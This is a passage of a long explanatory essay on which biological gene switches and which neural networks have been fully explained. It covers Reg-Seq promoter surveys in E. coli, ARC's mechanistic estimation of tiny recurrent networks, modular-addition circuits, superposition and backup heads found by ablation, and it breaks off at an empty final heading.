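The three famous systems might just be the ones that biologists studied first. One way to find out is to look at genes that nobody had studied in detail. Ireland and colleagues (2020), in *Deciphering the regulatory genome of Escherichia coli*, report that biologists knew nothing about the regulation of roughly 65 per cent of the promoters in *E. coli*, perhaps the best-understood organism. The work comes from Phillips's laboratory, which had earlier calculated the output of simple repression.

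Their method, Reg-Seq, covers many promoters in one experiment. For each promoter, the researchers order about 2,200 versions of a 160-letter stretch of DNA, in which each letter has a 10 per cent chance of being mutated. They attach a short identifying sequence, or barcode, to each version and put the collection into bacteria. They then count each barcode in the cells' DNA, to measure how common that version is, and in their RNA, to measure how strongly the cells express it.

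To find the letters that matter, they calculate the mutual information between two yes-or-no quantities. One, m, is whether a letter is mutated. The other, μ, is whether a given sequencing read came from RNA or DNA. The formula adds up four terms, one for each combination:

I = Σ p(m, μ) · log₂ [ p(m, μ) / (p(m)·p(μ)) ]

If a mutation at one position triples expression, 10 per cent of the DNA reads carry it, and half of all reads come from RNA, then a quarter of the RNA reads will carry the mutation and I is about 0.03 bits. If the mutation had no effect, I would be zero. A cluster of letters with high values marks a probable binding site. If mutations there raise expression, a repressor probably binds the site, and if they lower it, an activator or the polymerase probably does. The researchers then use the site as bait in an extract of broken cells and use mass spectrometry to identify the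 proteins that stick to it from the masses of their fragments.

The table shows Ireland and colleagues' findings for 113 genes in 12 growth conditions. The number of genes with several sites is the total minus the other groups.

| Arrangement found | Genes |
|---|---|
| no transcription factor site | 34 |
| one repressor site | 26 |
| one activator site | 11 |
| two or more sites | 24 |
| no active promoter | 18 |

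Of the 61 genes with at least one site, 37 had only one, and the most common arrangement was the single repressor site that Jacob and Monod had proposed. This suggests that simple switches are common in bacteria, but the method is also biased towards finding simple arrangements. It has trouble detecting weak sites beside strong ones, does poorly when many repressor sites control a promoter, and misses anything outside the 160 letters, which would include the distant partner sites in many DNA loops. It found all the known sites in 11 of 15 well-studied genes.

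Röschinger, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Environment-Dependent Regulatory Landscape of the E. coli Genome*, extended the method to 104 genes with 119 promoters. They put the DNA into the bacterial chromosome because their earlier work had shown that expression from plasmids depends strongly on the number of plasmids in the cell. They grew the bacteria in 39 conditions, including different sugars, antibiotics, salt shock and lack of oxygen. They estimate that databases have no description of how roughly 60 per cent of *E. coli* genes are regulated. The drop from the earlier figure of 65 per cent may reflect progress or only a different way of counting.

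Many binding sites were visible in only a few of the 39 growth conditions. The sites that activate the arabinose genes appeared only when the bacteria were growing on arabinose, and the gene yjbJ had visible sites in just 8 conditions. Binding by the repressor LexA was clear at five promoters in ordinary growth, but not after the researchers added hydrogen peroxide, which makes LexA cut itself. A biologist who doesn't know what a gene responds to may therefore see no sign that it is regulated.

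The lac operon's largest advantage was that Monod knew to add lactose. About 35 per cent of *E. coli* genes have no well-supported function, so nobody knows what to add when studying them. *Illuminating the Regulatory Dark Matter of E. coli* (Röschinger, 2026) puts the share without an assigned function at about 40 per cent.

Some results for well-studied genes differed from earlier findings. For 16 of these genes, databases listed 32 binding sites, and Röschinger and colleagues recovered 18. They had expected to see only 22, because the other 10 bind too weakly, lie too far away, or rest on test-tube evidence that nobody has confirmed in cells. Earlier experiments had also found that two proteins, MarA and SoxS, activate the gene tolC, but they used cells that overproduced the proteins. In the new experiments, neither protein activated tolC at natural levels, although both activated other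 promoters. Researchers therefore can't assume that a part behaves in a normal cell as it does in a test tube or an altered cell.

Röschinger and colleagues describe eight little-known genes in detail. They found at least 11 binding sites across seven of these genes, but could name the protein that binds at only four of the sites. One reason may be that breaking the cells open destroys the conditions that made the protein bind. The surveys can quickly produce a partial list of parts, but identifying each part and finding the signal it responds to are still slow.

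### When the system is a whole network

Surveys examine promoters one at a time, whereas systems biologists try to model many genes and proteins working together. *Modeling complexity* (MacLeod and Nersessian, 2018) draws on five years of observation and interviews in two laboratories that do this. The modellers, mostly engineers by training, described networks with equations for how the amount of each substance changes over time. These were much like the toggle's two equations but had many more terms.

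Ideally, a modeller starts with a complete diagram of the network and enough data to fix nearly all the rates, but MacLeod and Nersessian report "almost always a serious deficiency" in the data. Diagrams have gaps, and the available numbers come from experiments under different conditions, which introduces errors. Modellers rarely get their collaborators to do an experiment when they need it. Most have to estimate many of the rates by fitting the model to the behaviour it should explain.

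One modeller, for example, was trying to improve an existing model of how the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* breaks down glucose. Biologists knew that a compound called FBP peaks at the same level when the bacteria receive more glucose. The old model reproduced the peak at the initial glucose concentration but not at higher ones. She got some of the rates from a collaborator's data and had to estimate the rest, so the failure could have come from a wrong rate, a missing reaction or a badly chosen equation.

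These modellers seldom reach an account as complete as the one for simple repression. MacLeod and Nersessian think the modelled networks also look too small for the field's main goal of predicting how a living system will respond to an intervention such as a drug. They suggest that the limits of human thinking keep the networks small. Modellers learn what is wrong with a model by running it and following in their minds how a change spreads through it, which becomes harder as the network grows. MacLeod and Nersessian see small models as reasonable steps towards predictive ones and credit the modellers with some profound contributions.

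Two laboratories are a small sample, and neither was working on gene switches alone, but their difficulties closely match the missing conditions. The effect of each part depends on what happens elsewhere in the network, so properties measured in one setting may not hold in another. Nobody can change every part separately, and the data come from systems that are not identical.

### Chosen because easy, or first of many?

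Biologists chose easy systems. Monod studied a bacterial enzyme that the cell can live without, that experimenters can measure, and that appears when they add a sugar. Some of the most impressive calculations apply to versions of these systems that researchers had simplified on purpose. It would have been hard to start with a gene that the cell needs to survive, whose function is unknown, and that responds to an unknown signal. Many genes fit at least part of that description.

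Simon gave a reason to expect more systems that can be taken apart. He imagined two watchmakers who each build watches with 1,000 parts and must put down their work whenever the telephone rings. One adds the parts in a single sequence, and his unfinished watch falls to pieces when he puts it down. The other builds stable groups of ten parts, then combines those into groups of ten, so he loses only a little work at each interruption. If the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent for each part added, Simon estimated that the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long. The ratio is still about 2,000 after including the time both spend on assemblies that succeed. Complex systems should therefore evolve much sooner if they can form from stable subsystems.

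This argument concerns how complex things arise, and a stable subsystem need not be easy to study. *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, a set of reading notes on Simon's essay, records his remark that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape our observation and understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than we can manage. If so, the explained systems would look modular whether or not most systems are. MacLeod and Nersessian's account of small models describes a modern example of this bias.

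For single bacterial promoters, the evidence suggests that the switches explained so far are the first of many. The kind of switch that Jacob and Monod described recurs across the genome, and a survey can find its binding sites in genes that nobody had studied. Ireland and colleagues found five new groups of genes controlled by one repressor, GlpR, in addition to the four that biologists already knew. Modellers can use such discoveries as a starting point for the calculations that worked on the lac operon. The main obstacles are finding the right growth conditions and identifying the proteins, and both seem to require only more work.

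For gene networks, it is closer to the truth to say that the explained cases were chosen because they were easy. Lambda's decision after infection has known parts, a small genome and seventy years of research behind it, yet researchers still have not been able to calculate it. The 2012 sea urchin network model is the best evidence that harder cases can be explained, but it calculates when genes are on or off and takes the positions of the cells as given.

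Neither survey can show what fraction of promoters are as tractable as the lac operon's, because neither used a random sample. Both included famous genes, and their selection favoured genes whose protein levels vary widely between growth conditions. Testing a random sample of promoters, with longer stretches of DNA and in many more environments, would give a fairer estimate for *E. coli*. Animal genes would need a different method, because many of their control sites lie far from the start of the gene, beyond the stretch that Reg-Seq examines.

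## Which neural networks have been explained as fully?

Biologists needed decades to find out which proteins bind a promoter and how tightly. Researchers who study neural networks start with the equivalent information, because the file that defines a network lists every weight and connection exactly. They can also change any weight and rerun the network as often as they like. If the first two tests of completeness are taken literally, every network passes them, because its parts are listed and anyone can calculate its output from that list by running it.

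Being able to run a network and copy its weights doesn't explain much about how it works. Running a network to find out what it does is like growing *E. coli* on lactose to find out whether it makes β-galactosidase. Copying the weights to another computer is like moving an intact piece of control DNA into another cell. An explanation of a network has to pass stricter tests. Researchers should be able to say what each part does, calculate how well the network performs without trying it on examples, and rebuild its behaviour from their understanding of the parts.

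### Estimating accuracy from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has turned the demand for calculation into a measurable goal. In January 2026 it released a collection of networks, each trained on a simple task, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, or weights. According to *AlgZoo*, the post that introduced them, ARC's researchers more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters but have failed to fully understand one with 432.

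For ARC, explaining a network means producing a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's performance deduced from its weights. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the errors. Sampling assumes that the untried inputs resemble the ones tried.

A researcher at ARC illustrates the difference with a problem about prime factors. Suppose someone picks 1,000 numbers below a billion and finds that 530 of them have an even number of prime factors. Sampling would give an estimate of about 53 per cent for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimator starts from 50 per cent, because nothing known about the problem favours even or odd. It treats each number as a separate case, so the 30 extra even results move the estimate by only 30 in a billion. If the true share were far from 50 per cent, ARC would expect to find a reason,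 which the estimator could then take into account.

ARC judges these estimates by comparing their error with that of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. It also uses what it calls surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, the coincidences an explanation relies on and the surprise that remains once someone accepts the explanation. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss.

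ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies this to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. Without an explanation, the surprise is 256 bits, as if 256 coin tosses had all come up heads. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three of its four input combinations. Noting this takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. All the checks together take 23 bits and leave no surprise.

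A lower total means a better explanation. ARC calls a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the network, with both measured in bits.

### Ten parameters

ARC has spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest handles lists of two numbers, so it has to point to the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, which reads the numbers one at a time and updates a few hidden neurons after each. This one has two hidden neurons, A and B, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. If x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers, the neurons take these values after the first:

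A₁ = max(0, x₀)

B₁ = max(0, −x₀)

and these after the second:

A₂ = max(0, −aA₁ + bB₁ + x₁)

B₂ = max(0, cA₁ − dB₁ − x₁)

A₂ raises the score of the first position and lowers that of the second, and B₂ does the reverse. The network's answer is the position with the higher score. Two weights connect the input to the hidden neurons, four (a, b, c and d) connect the hidden neurons, and four more produce the scores.

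In the simplest case, a, b, c and d all equal 1. A₁ − B₁ is always x₀, so A₂ is the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₀, and B₂ is the amount by which x₀ exceeds x₁. With the numbers 3 and 5, A₂ is 2 and B₂ is 0, so the network picks the first position, which is correct because it holds the 3. ARC built this version by hand, and it never makes a mistake.

The trained network is messier. ARC first rescaled the neurons, without changing the network's output, so that the input weights became exactly 1 and −1. It then found that a and d lie between 0 and 1, while b and c are 1 or more. If we treat x₀ and x₁ as the coordinates of a point on a plane, the lines where a neuron switches on or off divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin.

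In four of the wedges, only one neuron is active after the second number, and the network always gives the right answer. For example, if x₀ is positive and B₂ is zero, x₁ must be at least c times x₀, so x₁ is the larger number and A₂ correctly favours the first position.

In the other two wedges, which contain the line x₀ = x₁ where the correct answer changes, both neurons are active. The second score minus the first equals px₀ − qx₁, where p and q are positive numbers set by the weights. If p and q were equal, the network would be perfect. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the line where the network's answer changes is off from the correct line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge. ARC draws the inputs so that all directions on the plane are equally likely. The chance that an input falls in one of the two slivers between these lines is therefore 1/2,048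 divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000.

The measured error rate is very close to this estimate, which took a few arithmetic operations to compute instead of tens of thousands of samples.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in the explanation:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether a, b, c and d are larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy wedges | 4 |
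| That p and q match to one part in 2,048 in each of the other two | 22 |

The middle row looks unnecessary because the sizes of a, b, c and d already determine it, but four bits make little difference. Training probably had to make p and q nearly equal, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that produced the network.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four hidden neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. It has too many regions for ARC to accept an explanation that checks them one by one, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat several regions at once. Their estimate of the network's accuracy is roughly as efficient as sampling. To test the method, they added random noise to the weights and checked the estimate for the altered networks too. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands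 this network, but is less sure than for the smaller one. The researchers also used the analysis to build a better version by hand, which is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is correct 95.3 per cent of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions. The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. After the sequence 3, 1, 5, neuron 2 holds 3 and neuron 4 holds 2.

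Neuron 7 holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar gaps, each with one earlier number left out of the comparison. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

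However, the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to any of them. The descriptions of the five known neurons are approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons become more complex. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections. ARC could therefore say what several parts do but could not calculate how often the whole network is right. The handmade network shows that leave-one-out maxima are a good way to do the task, but it is weak evidence about how the trained network does it.

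Readers worked on the problem in the comments under *AlgZoo*. One of them described neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest and the time since the largest appeared, which fitted their activity very closely (R² = 0.992). But the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this activity, and had not looked at large parts of the network. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations similarly described the nerve impulse before anyone had isolated the channels that produce it.

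Another reader, Martin Keane, found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the network's accuracy. As with gene deletions, this shows that the neurons are necessary but reveals little about what each one contributes. He also found that the network became 100 per cent accurate when he set every input except the two largest to zero. In his account, the network stores the position of the second-largest number as an angle that rotates as the network reads the list, and uses a smaller correction to record whether that number came before or after the largest.

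Someone asked in a reply whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step, so that the remaining steps can be combined into a single linear calculation. He wasn't sure this met the request, and his post describes the network's dynamics but doesn't derive its accuracy.

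### Progress on untrained networks

ARC's main advance since then concerns networks that have not learned anything. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a network with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer and never runs the network on an input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were more accurate than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and some needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic to reach the same error.

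The method starts by assuming that activations follow a bell curve, then corrects for the simplest departures from it. Training can make particular, more complicated departures important, and ARC does not yet have a general way to identify which ones to track. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports progress on trained two-layer networks. But in June 2026 the researcher who gave the prime-factor example wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case of detecting such structure and using it in an estimate.

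ARC has since opened the easier problem to outsiders in a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants receive the weights of a random network and must predict its neurons' average activations better than sampling does. The organisers call doing this for trained networks "remarkably hard". The closing date is 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, so the results are not yet available.

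### Addition by rotation

Researchers had claimed a full explanation of a much larger network three years before AlgZoo. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock face. On a clock with 113 positions, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 is 17 past 113.

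The transformers learned to add by using trigonometry, in three steps:

1. The network turns each number a into a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the point as a cosine and a sine.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.

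The network needs more than one frequency because, with only one, a wrong answer can score almost as well as the right one. With k = 1, the correct answer to the sum above, 17, scores 1 and 18 scores 0.998. With k = 20, 18 scores only 0.44, but 34 scores 0.998. Adding the scores for both frequencies gives 2 for 17, about 1.44 for 18 and about 1.58 for 34, so the right answer stands out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a later paper on the same task, reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks.

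Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies. They also used it to explain "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, starts getting new ones right. If the explanation is correct, the trigonometric parts should be traceable separately during training. They traced these parts and found that they had grown gradually well before the sudden improvement, which came when the network lost the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the approach to other mathematical operations.

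### The same task, different algorithms

The account is convincing for the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, but it does not hold for every network that learns to add. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that similar networks can learn at least one other algorithm, as well as more complicated procedures. Unlike the "Clock", which is the algorithm above, the "Pizza" averages the points for a and b. Their midpoint lies on the line through the centre halfway between the two angles, so its direction still determines the sum, but the signal is weak when the points are almost opposite each other. Which algorithm a network learns depends on the relative strength of its attention and its linear layers.

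Networks that do modular addition also differ in how many frequencies they use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for a clock with 113 positions. It claims that a single abstract algorithm lies behind all these variants. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds a similar trigonometric method in a recurrent network, and changes to the weights confirmed that the frequencies matter for the network's accuracy.

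Biologists have met this problem too. Atsumi and Little's altered phages could switch to lysis without the repression of cI that the natural phage uses. In both fields, explaining one system shows how the behaviour can arise, but not whether the next system works the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a method for estimating whether two networks share an explanation without first explaining either one, and demonstrates it on toy models and trained language models.

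### From explanation to proof

A stricter way to check an explanation is to use it to prove a mathematical guarantee about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues, 2024) does this for a small transformer trained to find the largest number in a list, giving several formal proofs that its accuracy is at least a certain value. The longest proof checks every possible input and gives the exact accuracy, while the shortest proves only that the accuracy is at least zero. Proofs that use an understanding of the network's structure fall between these two, and for the same length, better understanding gives a guarantee closer to the true accuracy.

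ARC supported this work but doubts that it will scale. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between any two parts of a network, even parts that have nothing to do with the behaviour, and these allowances add up. ARC also estimated the same transformer's accuracy by approximating the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were. Unlike a proof, the estimate could be wrong, so the two methods suit different purposes.

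Attempts to verify an explanation can also reveal gaps in it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* reports previously unidentified structure in networks trained on generalised versions of modular addition.

### Language models

Nobody has estimated a language model's overall accuracy from its weights. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director writes that he can test GPT-5.6 on randomly generated maths problems and find that it solves most of them, but cannot predict its success rate by analysing how the model works. Explanations of language models therefore cover single behaviours, which researchers have tried to make easier to isolate.

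In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* announced a method that changes the model itself. The researchers trained transformers with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has few connections. For a set of simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could without losing the behaviour. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models that predict text about equally well. Removing only these circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the tasks, which is more than most deletion experiments show.

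A model with few connections predicts text worse than a dense model of the same size. OpenAI's researchers also found it hard to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. To explain an existing dense model, they trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still works. But a circuit in the sparse model explains the dense model only as far as the translation is accurate.

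A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. This is the closest that work on language models has come to a list of parts with known functions.

Anthropic has instead studied a dense model that it had already released, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), its researchers replaced the model's neurons with a larger set of more interpretable units, called features. They then drew attribution graphs, each of which traces how features influence one another and the output for a single prompt. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers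 replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model produced "Sacramento", as their explanation predicted. However, they said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

### How the networks score

The table applies the four tests in their stricter form.

| Network | Parts have known jobs | Performance calculated from weights | New interventions predicted | Rebuilt from understood parts |
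|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters | yes | yes | yes, including weights that give no errors | yes |
| 32 parameters | mostly | yes, about as efficiently as sampling | yes, for noisy weights | yes, with higher accuracy |
| 432 parameters | about a third of the neurons | no | no | only as a different network |
| Modular addition | yes, in the networks studied | only in part | yes, for removed frequencies | the formula is exact, but not every network uses it |
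| Weight-sparse transformers | for simple tasks | no | partly, by removing circuits | partly, by pruning a trained model |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | for some prompts | no | in some cases | no |

The smallest networks meet the second test more strictly than simple repression does, because ARC read the ten weights from a file instead of inferring them from the network's output. But simple repression is part of a real organism, while a single line of code could do what the ten-parameter network does.

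Smaller networks aren't always better understood. The modular-addition transformer has far more weights than the 432-parameter network, yet researchers can explain much more clearly how it works.

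## Do the same conditions hold inside neural networks?

The seven conditions that helped biologists may be a better guide than size to which networks can be explained. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out a large advantage networks have over cells, which is that researchers can observe everything inside a network exactly, change any part of it at any moment and repeat the experiment perfectly. The paper compares this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of the body and the shape of every relevant molecule. That biologist would still have to work out what the reactions do together.

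### Neurons are not like genes

Neural networks don't come divided into units like the genes and binding sites that biologists could start from. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, which consists of binary instructions without the programmer's variable names. The weights correspond to the instructions, the architecture to the processor, and the activations to the memory. Nobody can understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, so engineers who take such programs apart must first divide the memory into variables and work out what each one holds.

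Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's variables. Features are the properties of the input that the network represents. Each neuron applies its non-linear function separately, and Olah thinks this often leads training to line up features with single neurons. He compares this to processors that work on whole bytes, which encourage programmers to store one thing in each byte. But many neurons don't match a single feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names.

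The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a pattern of activation across several neurons, and the patterns overlap. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, store three features. The patterns could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pattern, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero.

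| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | First feature read as | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| first and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can read a single active feature perfectly, but two active features each appear at half strength, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. The number of possible combinations of active features is larger still. With 1,000 features and at most three active at a time, there are about 167 million.

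An experimenter who recorded only the first neuron in the example would see it respond to all three features, and ablating it would disturb all three. Biologists had a similar problem with lambda's OR3 site, where a single mutation affected both Cro and CI. But they could purify Cro and CI and study each in a test tube.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks in 2022, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) concludes that it definitely occurs in at least some situations. In large language models it is still a hypothesis, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses. Neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. For example, two features represented across two neurons by the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) don't interfere with each other, but each neuron responds to both features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026),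 such neurons also appear in networks with capacity to spare, so they are weak evidence of superposition.

In either case, researchers have to find the features for themselves. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses it assumes that features are rarely active and add together. Davidson's group also made assumptions when they divided endo16's control region, but they had the mapped binding sites to guide them. Researchers mainly check a feature by changing it and seeing what happens, as Anthropic's team did when they replaced Texas with California.

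### Several explanations can fit the same network

Even a network with few, easily inspected neurons may have more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two ways to compute XOR are "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the researchers to search nearly all the candidate explanations.

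They tested every subset of the network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 536 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates that agreed with the neurons' activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could compute. They looked for ways to match each step of a formula to neurons in the network, so that changing the step always had the same effect as changing those neurons. They found 159 such matches, including some for each formula.

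Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation, and choosing the simplest still left more than one. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less unused capacity.

These counts probably exaggerate the conflict, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A network might perform the same step twice, as a cell can carry two copies of a gene. The finding that two different algorithms both fit is harder to dismiss. Monod's group also had two accounts of the constitutive mutants, an internal inducer and a repressor, but one mating experiment could distinguish between them. The matches in the XOR network, however, had already passed every intervention of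 the kind researchers normally use to test such claims.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should cover all of a network's internal states and justify leaving any part out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think matching the network's outputs isn't enough, and that the steps of an explanation should also match the activations at each layer. Another response is to accept several explanations if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

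### Does a small part do most of the work?

Sometimes one or two neurons account for much of a behaviour, even in large models. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gave four language models statements to judge as true or false, and measured how strongly each model preferred the right answer to the wrong one. In Llama-3-8B, they set a single neuron, in a layer of more than 11,000, to the value it has for the opposite kind of statement. The preference fell from 7.78 to 3.67. In the other three models, a pair of neurons had a similar effect, accounting for 54 to 57 per cent of the total.

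One repressor at one site has a comparable influence on the lac genes. These neurons carry the model's verdict on whether the statement is true, but the experiment doesn't show how the model computes it. The rest of the effect in the model is spread over many other parts. Other behaviours involve more parts. The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, involves over two dozen attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

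### Backups that hide a part's role

Researchers can delete any part of a network separately, but the result can mislead them. The GPT-2 circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three heads are mainly responsible for producing the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate.

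Deleting parts one at a time cannot reveal a backup. Suppose part A supplies 1 unit of output and part B supplies whatever A fails to supply. Deleting either part alone leaves the output at 1, so an experimenter would conclude that neither part matters, but deleting both reduces the output to 0. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single parts in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing.

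Their remedy is to delete each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and look for candidates whose deletion has a larger effect the second time. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing every possible set of three would take almost half a million deletions, but this method needs only two for each candidate. It ranked a true backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. However, someone has to identify the main heads first.

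Geneticists have the same problem, although Gong and colleagues don't make the comparison. Many genomes contain near-duplicate genes, and deleting one may have no visible effect unless the experimenter also deletes the other. Jacob's house with two doors works the same way, because the doors stay shut as long as either transmitter is working.

Ahmad and colleagues think that compensation usually has a different cause. In their account, some parts oppose the main signal all the time, and removing the signal simply releases this opposition. They describe a part's contribution to the verdict as

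E = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the main signal: 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the part contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 after the signal is removed. It appears to have come to the rescue, although its rule never changed.

A straight line fitted to each part's contribution at three signal strengths predicted its contribution at untested strengths fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 81 parts tested, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 reinforced it. The network's weights also roughly predicted how strongly each part would respond. Lambda has a similar arrangement. CI at high levels blocks its own gene, so if some CI disappears, production rises without any spare gene switching on.

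Both kinds of compensation may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten heads, one at a time, from the language model Pythia-410M. Backup heads responded more strongly, while other heads that normally suppress the model's preferred word almost stopped doing so. An ablation therefore measures a part's effect combined with the response of the rest of the network, and researchers need several ablations to separate the two.

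### Pieces in new surroundings

Neural networks do badly on separability, the condition that a part should work the same way elsewhere, because a part that compensates for another behaves differently depending on what else is present. The dense connections in ARC's 432-parameter network show the problem on a small scale.

The input can also change a part's role. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, describes two examples. Researchers found sentences that strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT and saw a clear pattern in them, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. In a months-long study, DeepMind researchers identified parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in a task, but those parts performed worse when the task's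 format changed slightly.

Simon's argument about near-decomposability suggests that the lack of separate modules is a serious obstacle. Olah thinks it matters less. A program written as one giant function is hard to understand, he says, but a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables is much harder. If researchers can find the right features, they can understand each weight as a connection between two of them, even in a network without separate modules. That is a reasonable hope for explaining the network's individual steps, but calculating its overall performance still requires adding up all the connections.

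### Behaviour, timescales and copies

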